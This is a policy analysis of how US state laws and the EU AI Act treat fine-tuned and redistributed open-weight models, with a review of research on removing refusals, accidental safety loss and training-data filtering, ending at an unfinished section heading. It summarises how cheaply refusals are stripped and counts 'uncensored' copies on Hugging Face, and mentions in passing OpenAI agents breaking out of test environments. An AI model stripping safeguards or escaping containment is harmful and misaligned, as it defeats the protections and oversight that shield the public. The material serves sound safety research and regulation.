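The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP only if that computing cost more than $100 million. Under a separate threshold for modifiers, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's full duties. The bill had no revenue test, and the funded laboratory used four times the compute threshold for modifiers, so the bill would probably have applied to it in full. The EU also has a separate test for modifiers,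 which compares their compute with a third of the original model's.

A modifier who stayed below the fine-tuning threshold had none of a developer's duties, but the original developer had duties covering derivatives of its model. Before release, it had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It had to explain how its tests accounted for later modifications, which the bill defined to include the removal of safeguards. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing such harm, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

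These duties also covered copies outside the developer's control. After release, however, SB 1047 required a developer to be able to shut down a model and to report safety incidents only for the derivatives it controlled. A company that published weights would not have broken the law merely because it could not shut down a stranger's copy, but it would have had to show that it took reasonable care before releasing the weights.

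The definition of a derivative covered unmodified copies and copies changed by means other than fine-tuning. But it covered a copy with less fine-tuning than the threshold only if that fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The bill's main threshold implies a price of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP. At that price, the medical firm's fine-tuning would have cost about $1,000 and the anonymous person's about $10, so neither copy was a derivative under a literal reading. The cost condition may have been a drafting mistake, since it left out the cheapest way of removing a safeguard. The duty to explain how tests dealt with later modifications had no minimum cost, so it would have closed part of this gap.

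SB 1047 also had stronger penalties than SB 53. The penalty for a first violation that caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. At the same implied price, that is about $30 million for the original developer in the example, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. The bill would also have voided any contract term that passed this liability to users in return for access to the model, so an original developer could not have protected itself with a licence that made every modifier responsible.

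### Foreign developers and federal law

All these laws depend on the state being able to hold a developer to account. SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies, and its revenue test is not limited to American sales. New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, which could include a Chinese model that people run there. But collecting a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the United States would be much harder.

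Whether the original model's training compute counts toward the 10^26 FLOP threshold makes almost no difference for a model as far below it as Kimi K2.5. Even if that compute counts, an American company would have to add about 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP before the total exceeded the threshold.

The choice of reading would matter for a foreign open-weight model that exceeded the threshold. If the foreign developer ignored California's law, a large American company that fine-tuned the model and sold access to it might be the only party the state could hold responsible. That company would have a large frontier developer's duties under the inherited-compute reading, but normally none under the own-compute reading. This is the best practical argument for inherited compute, although that reading would also cover the hospital group that only wants help with its notes.

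Federal policy does not fill the gap, since the White House's framework for cyber risk apparently leaves out open-weight models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, President Trump has also issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot normally repeal a state law by itself, but an act of Congress can override a state law, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

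A federal law could also change the state rules without overriding them. California and New York each allow a developer to meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has approved as at least equivalent. California's Department of Technology must align its recommended definitions with any that federal law adopts, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. If Congress decided whose compute counts, the department would have to take that decision into account.

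## Modified models under the EU AI Act

Unlike the three American states, the European Union has a test for when someone who modifies another developer's model takes on the same kind of duties as that developer. The test comes from guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued in July 2025, not from the AI Act itself. Few modifiers currently do enough training to meet it.

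### Providers, general-purpose models and systemic risk

The Act's rules on models apply to the "provider" of a "general-purpose AI (GPAI) model", meaning one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this definition is open to interpretation, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it.

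A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark, for payment or free of charge. Uploading a model to a public hub for the first time counts as placing it on the market, and the uploader is the provider, not the hub. The rules also cover companies outside the EU. A developer that keeps a model private may still have a provider's duties, because the Commission also counts internal use as placing on the market if that use is essential to a service for other people or affects their rights.

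The rules on models cover a model, even a free one, only if it is supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". The anonymous person in the invented example, who removed a model's refusals and posted the result, could argue that the rules don't apply because a hobbyist's upload isn't commercial.

The Act's heaviest duties for models concern "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that used less. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model isn't among the most advanced, but not by pointing to safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with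 safeguards still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider manages it.

The guidelines also establish, at least for classifying a model, when compute spent on an earlier model counts toward a new one, which California's law leaves open. A model's total includes the compute used to produce any existing weights it starts from, but a distilled model's total excludes the compute used to produce the model whose answers it learned from. The Commission uses a separate test, rather than the model's total compute, to determine whether the modifier is its provider.

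### The one-third test

The Act's introductory text recognizes that people may turn a model into a new one by modifying it, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission considers the modifier to be the provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

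The test applies only to anyone other than the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original developer is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would therefore have been easier to cross when modifying a large model than when making a similar change to a small one. The Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to change a model's systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

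The modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original developer used. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

In the invented example, the original developer used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and one third of that is 10^26 FLOP. The table adds a second laboratory, which uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the same model on about 830 billion new tokens.

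| Who | Added compute (FLOP) | Original compute known (line at 10^26) | Original compute unknown (line at 3.3 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software firm | About 10^21 | Below | Below |
| Funded laboratory | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| Second laboratory | 5 × 10^24 | Below | Above |
| Anonymous person | About 10^19 | Below | Below |
| Redistributor | Close to none | Below | Below |

The second laboratory is the hard case because its status as a provider depends on whether it knows the original figure, even though the model and its dangers are the same either way. If it knows the figure, its change is only 5% of the amount that would make it a provider. If it doesn't, a lower amount applies, and the same change is one and a half times that amount.

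A modifier who doesn't know the original model's compute almost always faces a lower threshold, because one third of the compute of any model above 10^25 FLOP is more than the substitute value. The exception is a model that used less compute but that the Commission has designated as a systemic risk. The original developer can also withhold the compute figure from modifiers without breaking a rule. According to a European Commission question-and-answer page, providers must record their computational resources in the documents they keep for the authorities, but the page does not list compute among the information they must give to businesses building on the model.

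The second laboratory could show that it was below the one-third threshold with a rough estimate of the original compute. Anyone with the weights can work out that the model has one trillion active parameters. The laboratory's change would exceed a third of the original compute only if the original training used less than 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At six operations per parameter per token, that would be fewer than 2.5 trillion tokens. The Commission gives an example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters that was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so it is very unlikely that a model more than 250 times larger was trained on fewer. The guidelines don't specify whether the Commission would accept this argument, but it fits their wording, since the substitute applies only to people who cannot make an estimate.

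The 30% margin the Commission allows for estimates can also change the result for the funded laboratory, which is only 20% above the line. If the laboratory's best estimate of the original compute were 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, the line would move to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the laboratory would no longer meet the test.

### Cursor, chains and merged models

The test covers at least one real modification if the published figures are right. Cursor says that 85% of the training behind Composer 2.5 was its own, nearly six times as much as went into the base model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor would therefore normally be the model's provider if it offers Composer 2.5 in the EU. The model's estimated total of 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP is also above the Act's threshold for presuming a systemic risk, although Kimi K2.5 is below it. This is a calculation from Cursor's and Epoch AI's figures, not a decision by the Commission, and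 Cursor could argue that a model built for programming isn't general enough or isn't among the most advanced. Even so, the EU rules may apply to a modified model that is well outside California's law.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not specify whether several smaller changes by the same modifier count together toward the threshold. Counting them together would make sense, because otherwise a company could avoid the test by dividing its training into stages. But this would not cover a series of changes by unconnected modifiers. If four of them in turn each add compute worth 30% of the original, the last copy has had more than twice the original amount of training, though none of the four has exceeded the threshold.

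A merged model could also count as a systemic risk without having a provider who must manage that risk. Suppose someone merges two separately trained open-weight models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The guidelines count the compute behind all the combined weights, so the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. But merging takes almost no training, so the person who did it doesn't meet the one-third test. The Commission could respond by deciding, under the general standard instead of the compute test, that the merger had significantly changed the model's systemic risk.

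### Whether the test can catch removed refusals

Removing refusals takes far too little compute to meet the one-third test. The anonymous person used a ten-millionth of the amount needed. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

Since the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could try to apply the "significant change" standard directly. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, and Orrick reads them as allowing triggers other than compute. The standard lists systemic risk separately from capabilities, which would be pointless if only a gain in capabilities counted. A copy that helps with a biological weapon when the original would have refused plausibly presents a higher risk, even if both models have the same knowledge.

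The anonymous person would have a strong defence, however. A developer can't escape the systemic-risk rules by adding refusals, because the Commission looks at what the model could do without them. It is therefore hard to argue that removing the refusals changes the systemic risk. The Commission makes large-scale modifiers responsible because it expects them to create risks that the original provider could not foresee. That reason also doesn't apply here, since any developer who publishes weights can foresee that somebody will remove the refusals. This suggests that the Commission expects the original provider to deal with that risk before release.

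The Commission's question-and-answer page strengthens the defence by telling modifiers that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" the change uses more than a third of the original compute. Neither the guidelines nor the page is legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission would find it awkward to fine a modifier for relying on its own advice.

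If the Commission did win that argument, the effect would be much greater than under SB 53, which requires only disclosure. A provider of a model with systemic risk must reduce the risk, which seems hard to do while publishing a copy with its refusals removed, so the standard would come close to a ban on such copies. It would also impose the same duties on a researcher who publishes such a copy commercially to help others test safeguards, so it is poorly suited to this purpose.

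### What a modifier owes after crossing the line

A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must document the model for the authorities, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These four duties cover only the modification and the data used for it. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the documentation as a supplement to the original provider's. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The original provider is still responsible for its own model, so both may have to comply, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out.

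The funded laboratory has more to do, because it started from a model with systemic risk and the Commission presumes that its version has comparable capabilities. It must:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that it will meet it, which could be before the training begins;
- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
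- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and misuse.

The Commission's two texts differ on whether these duties also cover only the change. The question-and-answer page describes a modifier's obligations as documenting the modification. The guidelines apply that limit to the documents, the copyright policy and the training summary, but state no limit when they require a modifier of a systemic-risk model to comply with the systemic-risk duties. The guidelines are easier to apply, since the laboratory can't test its own 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of training separately from the resulting model.

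A company can also become a provider without changing the model. Suppose the original developer clearly bars use of its model in the EU, but the medical firm builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway. The guidelines treat the firm as the model's provider. Its duties would presumably cover the whole model, since the original developer has none in the EU. An open-weight developer could therefore use its licence to move the Act's duties to its European users, some of whom may not have noticed the exclusion.

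### The open-source exemption

Publishing a model under a free and open-source licence removes some duties, but only for models without systemic risk. The provider does not have to appoint a representative in the EU or write documentation for authorities and for businesses that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

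The European Commission considers a model open-source only if anyone can obtain, use, alter and redistribute it without paying, and the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. The developer can still sell optional support. It can also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety without losing the open-source exemption, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups.

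Many people call any model they can download "open", so an open-weight model may not meet these conditions. The exemption also doesn't pass automatically from an original model to its derivatives. The licence must let people redistribute modified versions on different terms, including closed ones. A modifier that does enough training to become a provider and then charges for access must provide the full documentation for its change, even if the original developer was exempt.

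The exemption makes no difference to most modifiers because they aren't providers. It doesn't help the funded laboratory either, because its model carries systemic risk.

### Rules on AI systems

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products built around a trained model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The rules for "high-risk" systems depend mainly on what the system is for, so they can apply to a modifier who used very little compute.

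Article 25 of the Act deals with people who change somebody else's system. A distributor, importer, user organization or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, which then remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

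A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original safety assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For example, a hospital group that uses a general chatbot to choose between job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system without training anything.

Under draft guidance from May 2026, summarized in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system presented as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses. The medical firm would be the provider of its own product from the start, so its responsibility would not depend on Article 25. The product may not be high-risk if it only drafts notes for a doctor to check, but it is much more likely to be if it is a medical device that recommends treatment.

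These rules do not apply yet. Mayer Brown reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, including medical devices. A system already in service by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a modification could bring an older product under the rules.

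Article 25 is unlikely to apply to the anonymous person or the redistributor, because they publish weights rather than a finished product with a high-risk purpose. The Act's bans on certain systems, such as those made to create sexual images of real people without their consent, also depend on what a system does rather than on compute.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model or recall it from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A small laboratory with few sales could therefore face a large fine, whereas SB 53's penalties apply only to companies with high revenue.

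On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly mentioned recall as an option for extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), this was the first time the Commission had done so in connection with particular incidents. Recall is much less useful for open weights, because it would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

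The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some asked about safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies; a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

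The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether any received a request as the modifier of another developer's model. A modifier above the one-third threshold must provide a training summary, so the recipients could include one. There is no public sign that the Commission has used its powers against a modified model as such.

Complaints could bring a case involving a modified model to the AI Office's attention. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on others' models. A business that integrates a model into its product can complain that the model's provider has broken the rules, for instance by withholding required information. But if a modifier is not a provider, it has no provider's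 duties to break.

Time limits will also affect modified models. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that now releases a large enough modification of one of those models may have to comply before the original developer does. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that draft procedural rules from October 2026 would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years. This would help the Commission deal with derivatives that attract attention only long after release.

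The guidelines appear unchanged. Mayer Brown gives April and July 2026 as dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, which might suggest a new version, but the document is dated 18 July 2025 and the thresholds the firm describes are the same. The Commission could still revise the guidelines, since it promises a review when experience or technology makes one necessary. It calls the one-third test "primarily forward-looking" and expects more modifiers to meet it as they use more compute.

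## Whether built-in safeguards survive modification

Rules for large developers can make modified copies safer only through what those developers build into the weights. Developers of open-weight models usually train them to refuse harmful requests, but people who modify the models can undo this training cheaply or even by accident. The protection from keeping dangerous material out of the original training data seems to last much longer, though the best evidence comes from small models and covers one narrow kind of knowledge.

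### Refusals and the knowledge behind them

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Safety training comes later. In its most common form, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly. If raters score refusals above answers that explain how to make a toxin, the model learns to refuse, but it need not forget the underlying chemistry.

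Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested the knowledge of Meta's Llama 3 models with harmless multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons, and their refusals with openly dangerous requests. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. With the refusals removed, compliance rose to as much as 95%, while the knowledge scores hardly changed.

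*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for why refusals are so fragile. It cites evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and depends on a small share of the weights. Another explanation is that pretraining uses far more data than safety training, so a model tends to slip back towards its earlier behaviour when someone trains it further.

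Filters and monitoring that run outside the model give a downloaded copy even less protection. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that users can "trivially" disable them (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). A developer's tests of its hosted service can therefore make a model look much safer than the downloaded version is.

### The cost of deliberate removal

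Removing refusals has been easy for years. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a 2025 paper, reports that Lermen and Rogers-Smith cut refusals of unsafe instructions from 100% to about 1% in Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Another team needed only 100 training examples to remove refusals, and Dombrowski and colleagues needed 51.

Removing safeguards doesn't always make a model less useful. Dombrowski and colleagues tried two removal methods. One typically made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models. The other left the answers about as good as before.

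Researchers have tried to make safeguards more durable through "unlearning", further training meant to suppress a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. In the second update to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite studies that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples. The Singapore Consensus gives a slightly more favorable assessment, in which the best methods withstand up to several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights.

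### Why the gap grows with model size

The Safety Gap Toolkit, a set of programs that anyone can use, combines knowledge and compliance in one number:

effective dangerous capability = knowledge score × share of dangerous requests answered

The "safety gap" is the difference between a model's combined score without its safeguards and its combined score with them. The combined score is the model's knowledge score multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it answers. Among the Llama 3 models, the knowledge score rose from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion. With safeguards in place, the combined score stayed below 0.05 for most sizes because the models refused almost all dangerous requests. If removing the safeguards led both the smallest and the largest model to answer 95% of these requests, their combined scores would be about 0.52 and 0.81. The larger model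 has the wider gap because its knowledge score is higher. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

The trend matters more than the exact values. The knowledge questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing but answered every dangerous request would still score about 0.25. The formula also assumes that a model is as good at answering dangerous questions as harmless ones, which may overstate the danger. Both model families date from 2024, and neither had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

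Still, the trend is a good reason to test open-weight models without their safeguards, since a large model can look about as safe as a small one when tested with its refusals in place. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run such tests. OpenAI ran them for its gpt-oss models in 2025. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI reported that versions fine-tuned to be harmful did not reach its threshold for high capability. The Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, still calls such testing uncommon.

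### Accidental loss through ordinary fine-tuning

A modifier can also weaken refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless examples from standard training sets could be enough. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that later studies have reproduced the effect in several families of open-weight models. This probably happens because training for a new task changes some of the weights that refusals depend on.

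Two recent papers studied cases similar to the medical firm in the invented example. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on medical exam questions, with no harmful material. The resulting model answered 79% of the medical questions correctly, but attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 33% to 38% of the time on three safety tests. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two published medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built from. The smaller medical model scored 4.50 for safety, compared with 5.60 for its base model, and the larger one's score dropped by more.

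Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical fine-tuning had made three families of models less safe and one consistently safer. In a fifth, the effect depended on the model's size. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tracked four models through repeated passes over the training data. Safety generally worsened at first and then improved. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, and a Qwen model that was relatively unsafe at the start had become safer. Only the smallest, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, became more harmful on average.

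Some of that apparent recovery may come from poor measurement. The same paper found that some answers were incoherent or irrelevant, and that the AI models used to judge the answers gave unreliable verdicts. An incoherent answer may count as safe even though the model hasn't refused anything. *SafeTune* adds that results vary between safety tests even within one model family, so a single test is a poor guide.

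The medical firm could easily miss the loss of safeguards. It would naturally check whether the model writes better clinical notes, and a model can improve at that while becoming more willing to answer dangerous requests. Doctors using it inside a hospital are unlikely to make such requests. The loss matters more if the firm publishes its copy or offers it to the public, because other people can then use a weakened model that the firm believes is safe.

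There are tools to prevent or repair the damage. *RefusalGuard* is a fine-tuning method that tries to preserve refusals. It scored slightly lower on the new task than ordinary fine-tuning but weakened refusals much less. *SafeTune* is a library of such methods, including some that restore safety after fine-tuning, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) offers a patch for finished models that needs no further training. But all of these depend on whoever modifies the model knowing about the problem and choosing to fix it.

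### Filtering the original training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place, so that anyone modifying it would have to teach it that material rather than just remove its refusals.

The researchers chose biology relevant to weapons as their test subject and filtered the training data in up to two stages. A keyword search first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list, which caught about 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. A small AI classifier could then review the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

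O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For a "strong filter" model, they removed everything the keyword search had flagged. For a "weak filter" model, they used the classifier in the last phase of training, which cut the share of documents removed in that phase from about 9% to 5%. For comparison, they protected models with "circuit breaking", a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. They tested it alone and with extra training against attacks.

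Before any tampering, the filtered models did no better than chance when judging each possible answer to a question separately. Circuit breaking worked slightly better on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Neither approach harmed general knowledge much.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with circuit breaking or similar defences. They also kept their protection through the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, whereas this fine-tuning quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

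This attack was heavy by the standards of earlier research, but it took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The formula for training compute gives about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/1,800 of what the original training used. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is little fine-tuning in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more.

The researchers expect suitable training text to be the harder thing to obtain. The collection they used, together with related test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and it contained only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Real instructions for weapons might be harder to collect. Nobody yet knows how much of this material an attacker would need.

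Fine-tuning a model with one trillion active parameters on 300 million tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. In the invented example, that is roughly 180 times what the anonymous person used to remove refusals, but less than twice what the medical firm used for its product. If filtering worked equally well at that size, which nobody has shown, it would stop a casual modifier but not necessarily a small, determined organization.

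The medical firm would probably leave the protection in place, since it trains on only 170 million tokens and has no interest in weapons. The experiment can't confirm this, because clinical text is closer to the filtered subject than encyclopedia articles are. The funded laboratory is more of a worry because it adds 20 trillion tokens, about 36 times as many as the test models saw in their entire training. If it doesn't filter them, it could restore the missing knowledge without noticing.

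### Where filtering falls short

Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer with each question, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such passages can also read them, so the model may add little to the danger.

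Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small set of documents but can be rude or compliant without any special knowledge. If they are right, filtering cannot replace refusals for requests that need no specialist information, such as one for a threatening letter.

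Hacking is a difficult case because much of the knowledge it needs is ordinary programming. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite coding as a valuable ability that people can also misuse. A developer could leave detailed descriptions of attacks out of the training data, but would be unlikely to remove the programming skill that customers pay for. *Deep Ignorance* didn't test hacking, so it offers little reassurance about models such as GLM-5.3.

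Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Keeping nude images out of the training data can reduce a model's ability to produce such material. The Singapore Consensus identifies shared filters for abuse material as a good subject for cooperation, because no developer benefits from having that material in its data.

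The experiment was also limited to text-only models that had no chatbot training and were less capable than other open models of their size. Multiple-choice questions cannot show whether somebody could build a weapon, and a stronger attack might succeed where these failed. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about biological threats to the training data, but this gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often increased the filtered models' test scores.

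The developer also has to decide which subjects to filter out before pretraining, the most expensive stage of training. If the developer recognizes a danger only afterwards, it must retrain the model or rely on less durable protection.

### How mature experts think these safeguards are

In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues concluded that technical protections for open-weight models "remain immature". In the full 2026 report, published in February, Bengio and colleagues are more positive about filtering, which they say can prevent hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But they still list the real-world effectiveness of these techniques as a major evidence gap.

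The Singapore Consensus ranks careful selection of training data as the safeguard currently hardest to remove after release. It adds that researchers don't know which capabilities this works for, or how to do it well at large scale.

These judgments are less independent than they seem. The Singapore Consensus takes its tenfold figure from *Deep Ignorance*, and the figure in the 2026 report matches it. Stephen Casper, who jointly led the *Deep Ignorance* research, was also a lead writer of the Consensus and a member of the report's writing group. Most of the confidence in filtering rests on one set of experiments, though this overlap is no reason to doubt the result.

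### What upstream standards leave in the copy

A safety standard for original developers can require very different things, and few of them change the weights.

| What the original developer must do | What remains in a modified copy |
|---|---|
| Filter requests, monitor use and close abusive accounts | Nothing |
| Protect unreleased weights from theft | Nothing, once the developer publishes them |
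| Publish safety plans and reports | Nothing in the weights, though modifiers may learn what to test |
| Test the model with its safeguards removed | Nothing in the weights, though the results may stop or delay publication |
| Train the model to refuse | Often some refusals after harmless fine-tuning, but few or none after deliberate removal |
| Suppress dangerous knowledge after pretraining | Some protection, which a modest amount of fine-tuning can undo |
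| Filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data | A lasting gap in knowledge, until someone trains it back in or supplies it with the request |

The American state laws mostly require plans, assessments and reports, and leave the choice of safeguards to the developer. A company could follow a detailed safety plan and still publish a model whose only built-in protection is refusal training. EU law goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risk. The European Commission's view that a model with safeguards still poses the underlying risk fits the evidence that refusal training hides a capability without removing it.

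Even if a law required developers to filter their pretraining data, compliance would be hard to check at present. *Deep Ignorance* noted in August 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it or how they measured success. Without those details, a modifier can't tell which gaps in the model's knowledge to preserve, and a regulator can't easily distinguish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that has learned to refuse requests for it.

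## What stays with a model when it is redistributed

A hub such as Hugging Face gives each uploaded model its own page, called a repository. When someone republishes a modified model, the new page contains the weights, with whatever safeguards they still have, but it includes the documentation, usage rules and licence only if the redistributor copies them too. Copies with refusals removed now outnumber the models they came from, and redistributors often shorten, change or omit the documents that should go with a copy.

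### Counting models without refusals

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, which it calls "uncensored." The company searched Hugging Face for material published between January 2024 and early March 2026, using 55 search terms, some in Chinese or Japanese. It also went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected about 30% as irrelevant, which left 12,360 repositories.

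| Kind of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Datasets for harmful purposes | 178 |

Modifiers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until October 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. 10a Labs links the rise to new software that made these models easier to produce. The number of accounts publishing them also grew, from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

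These figures could be too high or too low. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and the company did not measure how often it was wrong. The search did not cover private collections or other hubs, such as China's ModelScope, and could easily miss a model whose name and description did not indicate the change. It also counted repositories, so the same weights in two formats appear twice.

A repository labelled "uncensored" may still contain a model that refuses some requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, who identified 8,608 such models on Hugging Face and found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

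### A few accounts make most of the copies

The 3,471 originals have 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per model, but the number varies widely. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one modifier's 192 models, more than nine per model. Without that modifier, the average falls to about 1.9.

Removing refusals and redistributing the result are mostly the work of different people. Only 24% of the accounts that published originals also published compressed copies. Most originals come from many occasional contributors, and 61% of the accounts that published originals published only one. Redistribution is much more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52% of the copies.

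Those three accounts differ in how much they specialize in uncensored models. The largest takes requests from the public, and about 80% of its output is uncensored. The third belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 364 of which appear in the count. Compressing other people's models is an ordinary and useful service. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) says the individuals and small groups who do this influence much of what typical users can run.

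Companies use the same channels. One business that sells access to AI models commissioned an uncensored model from an established modifier, and community accounts then repackaged it in 73 versions.

### Why removing one page leaves the copies

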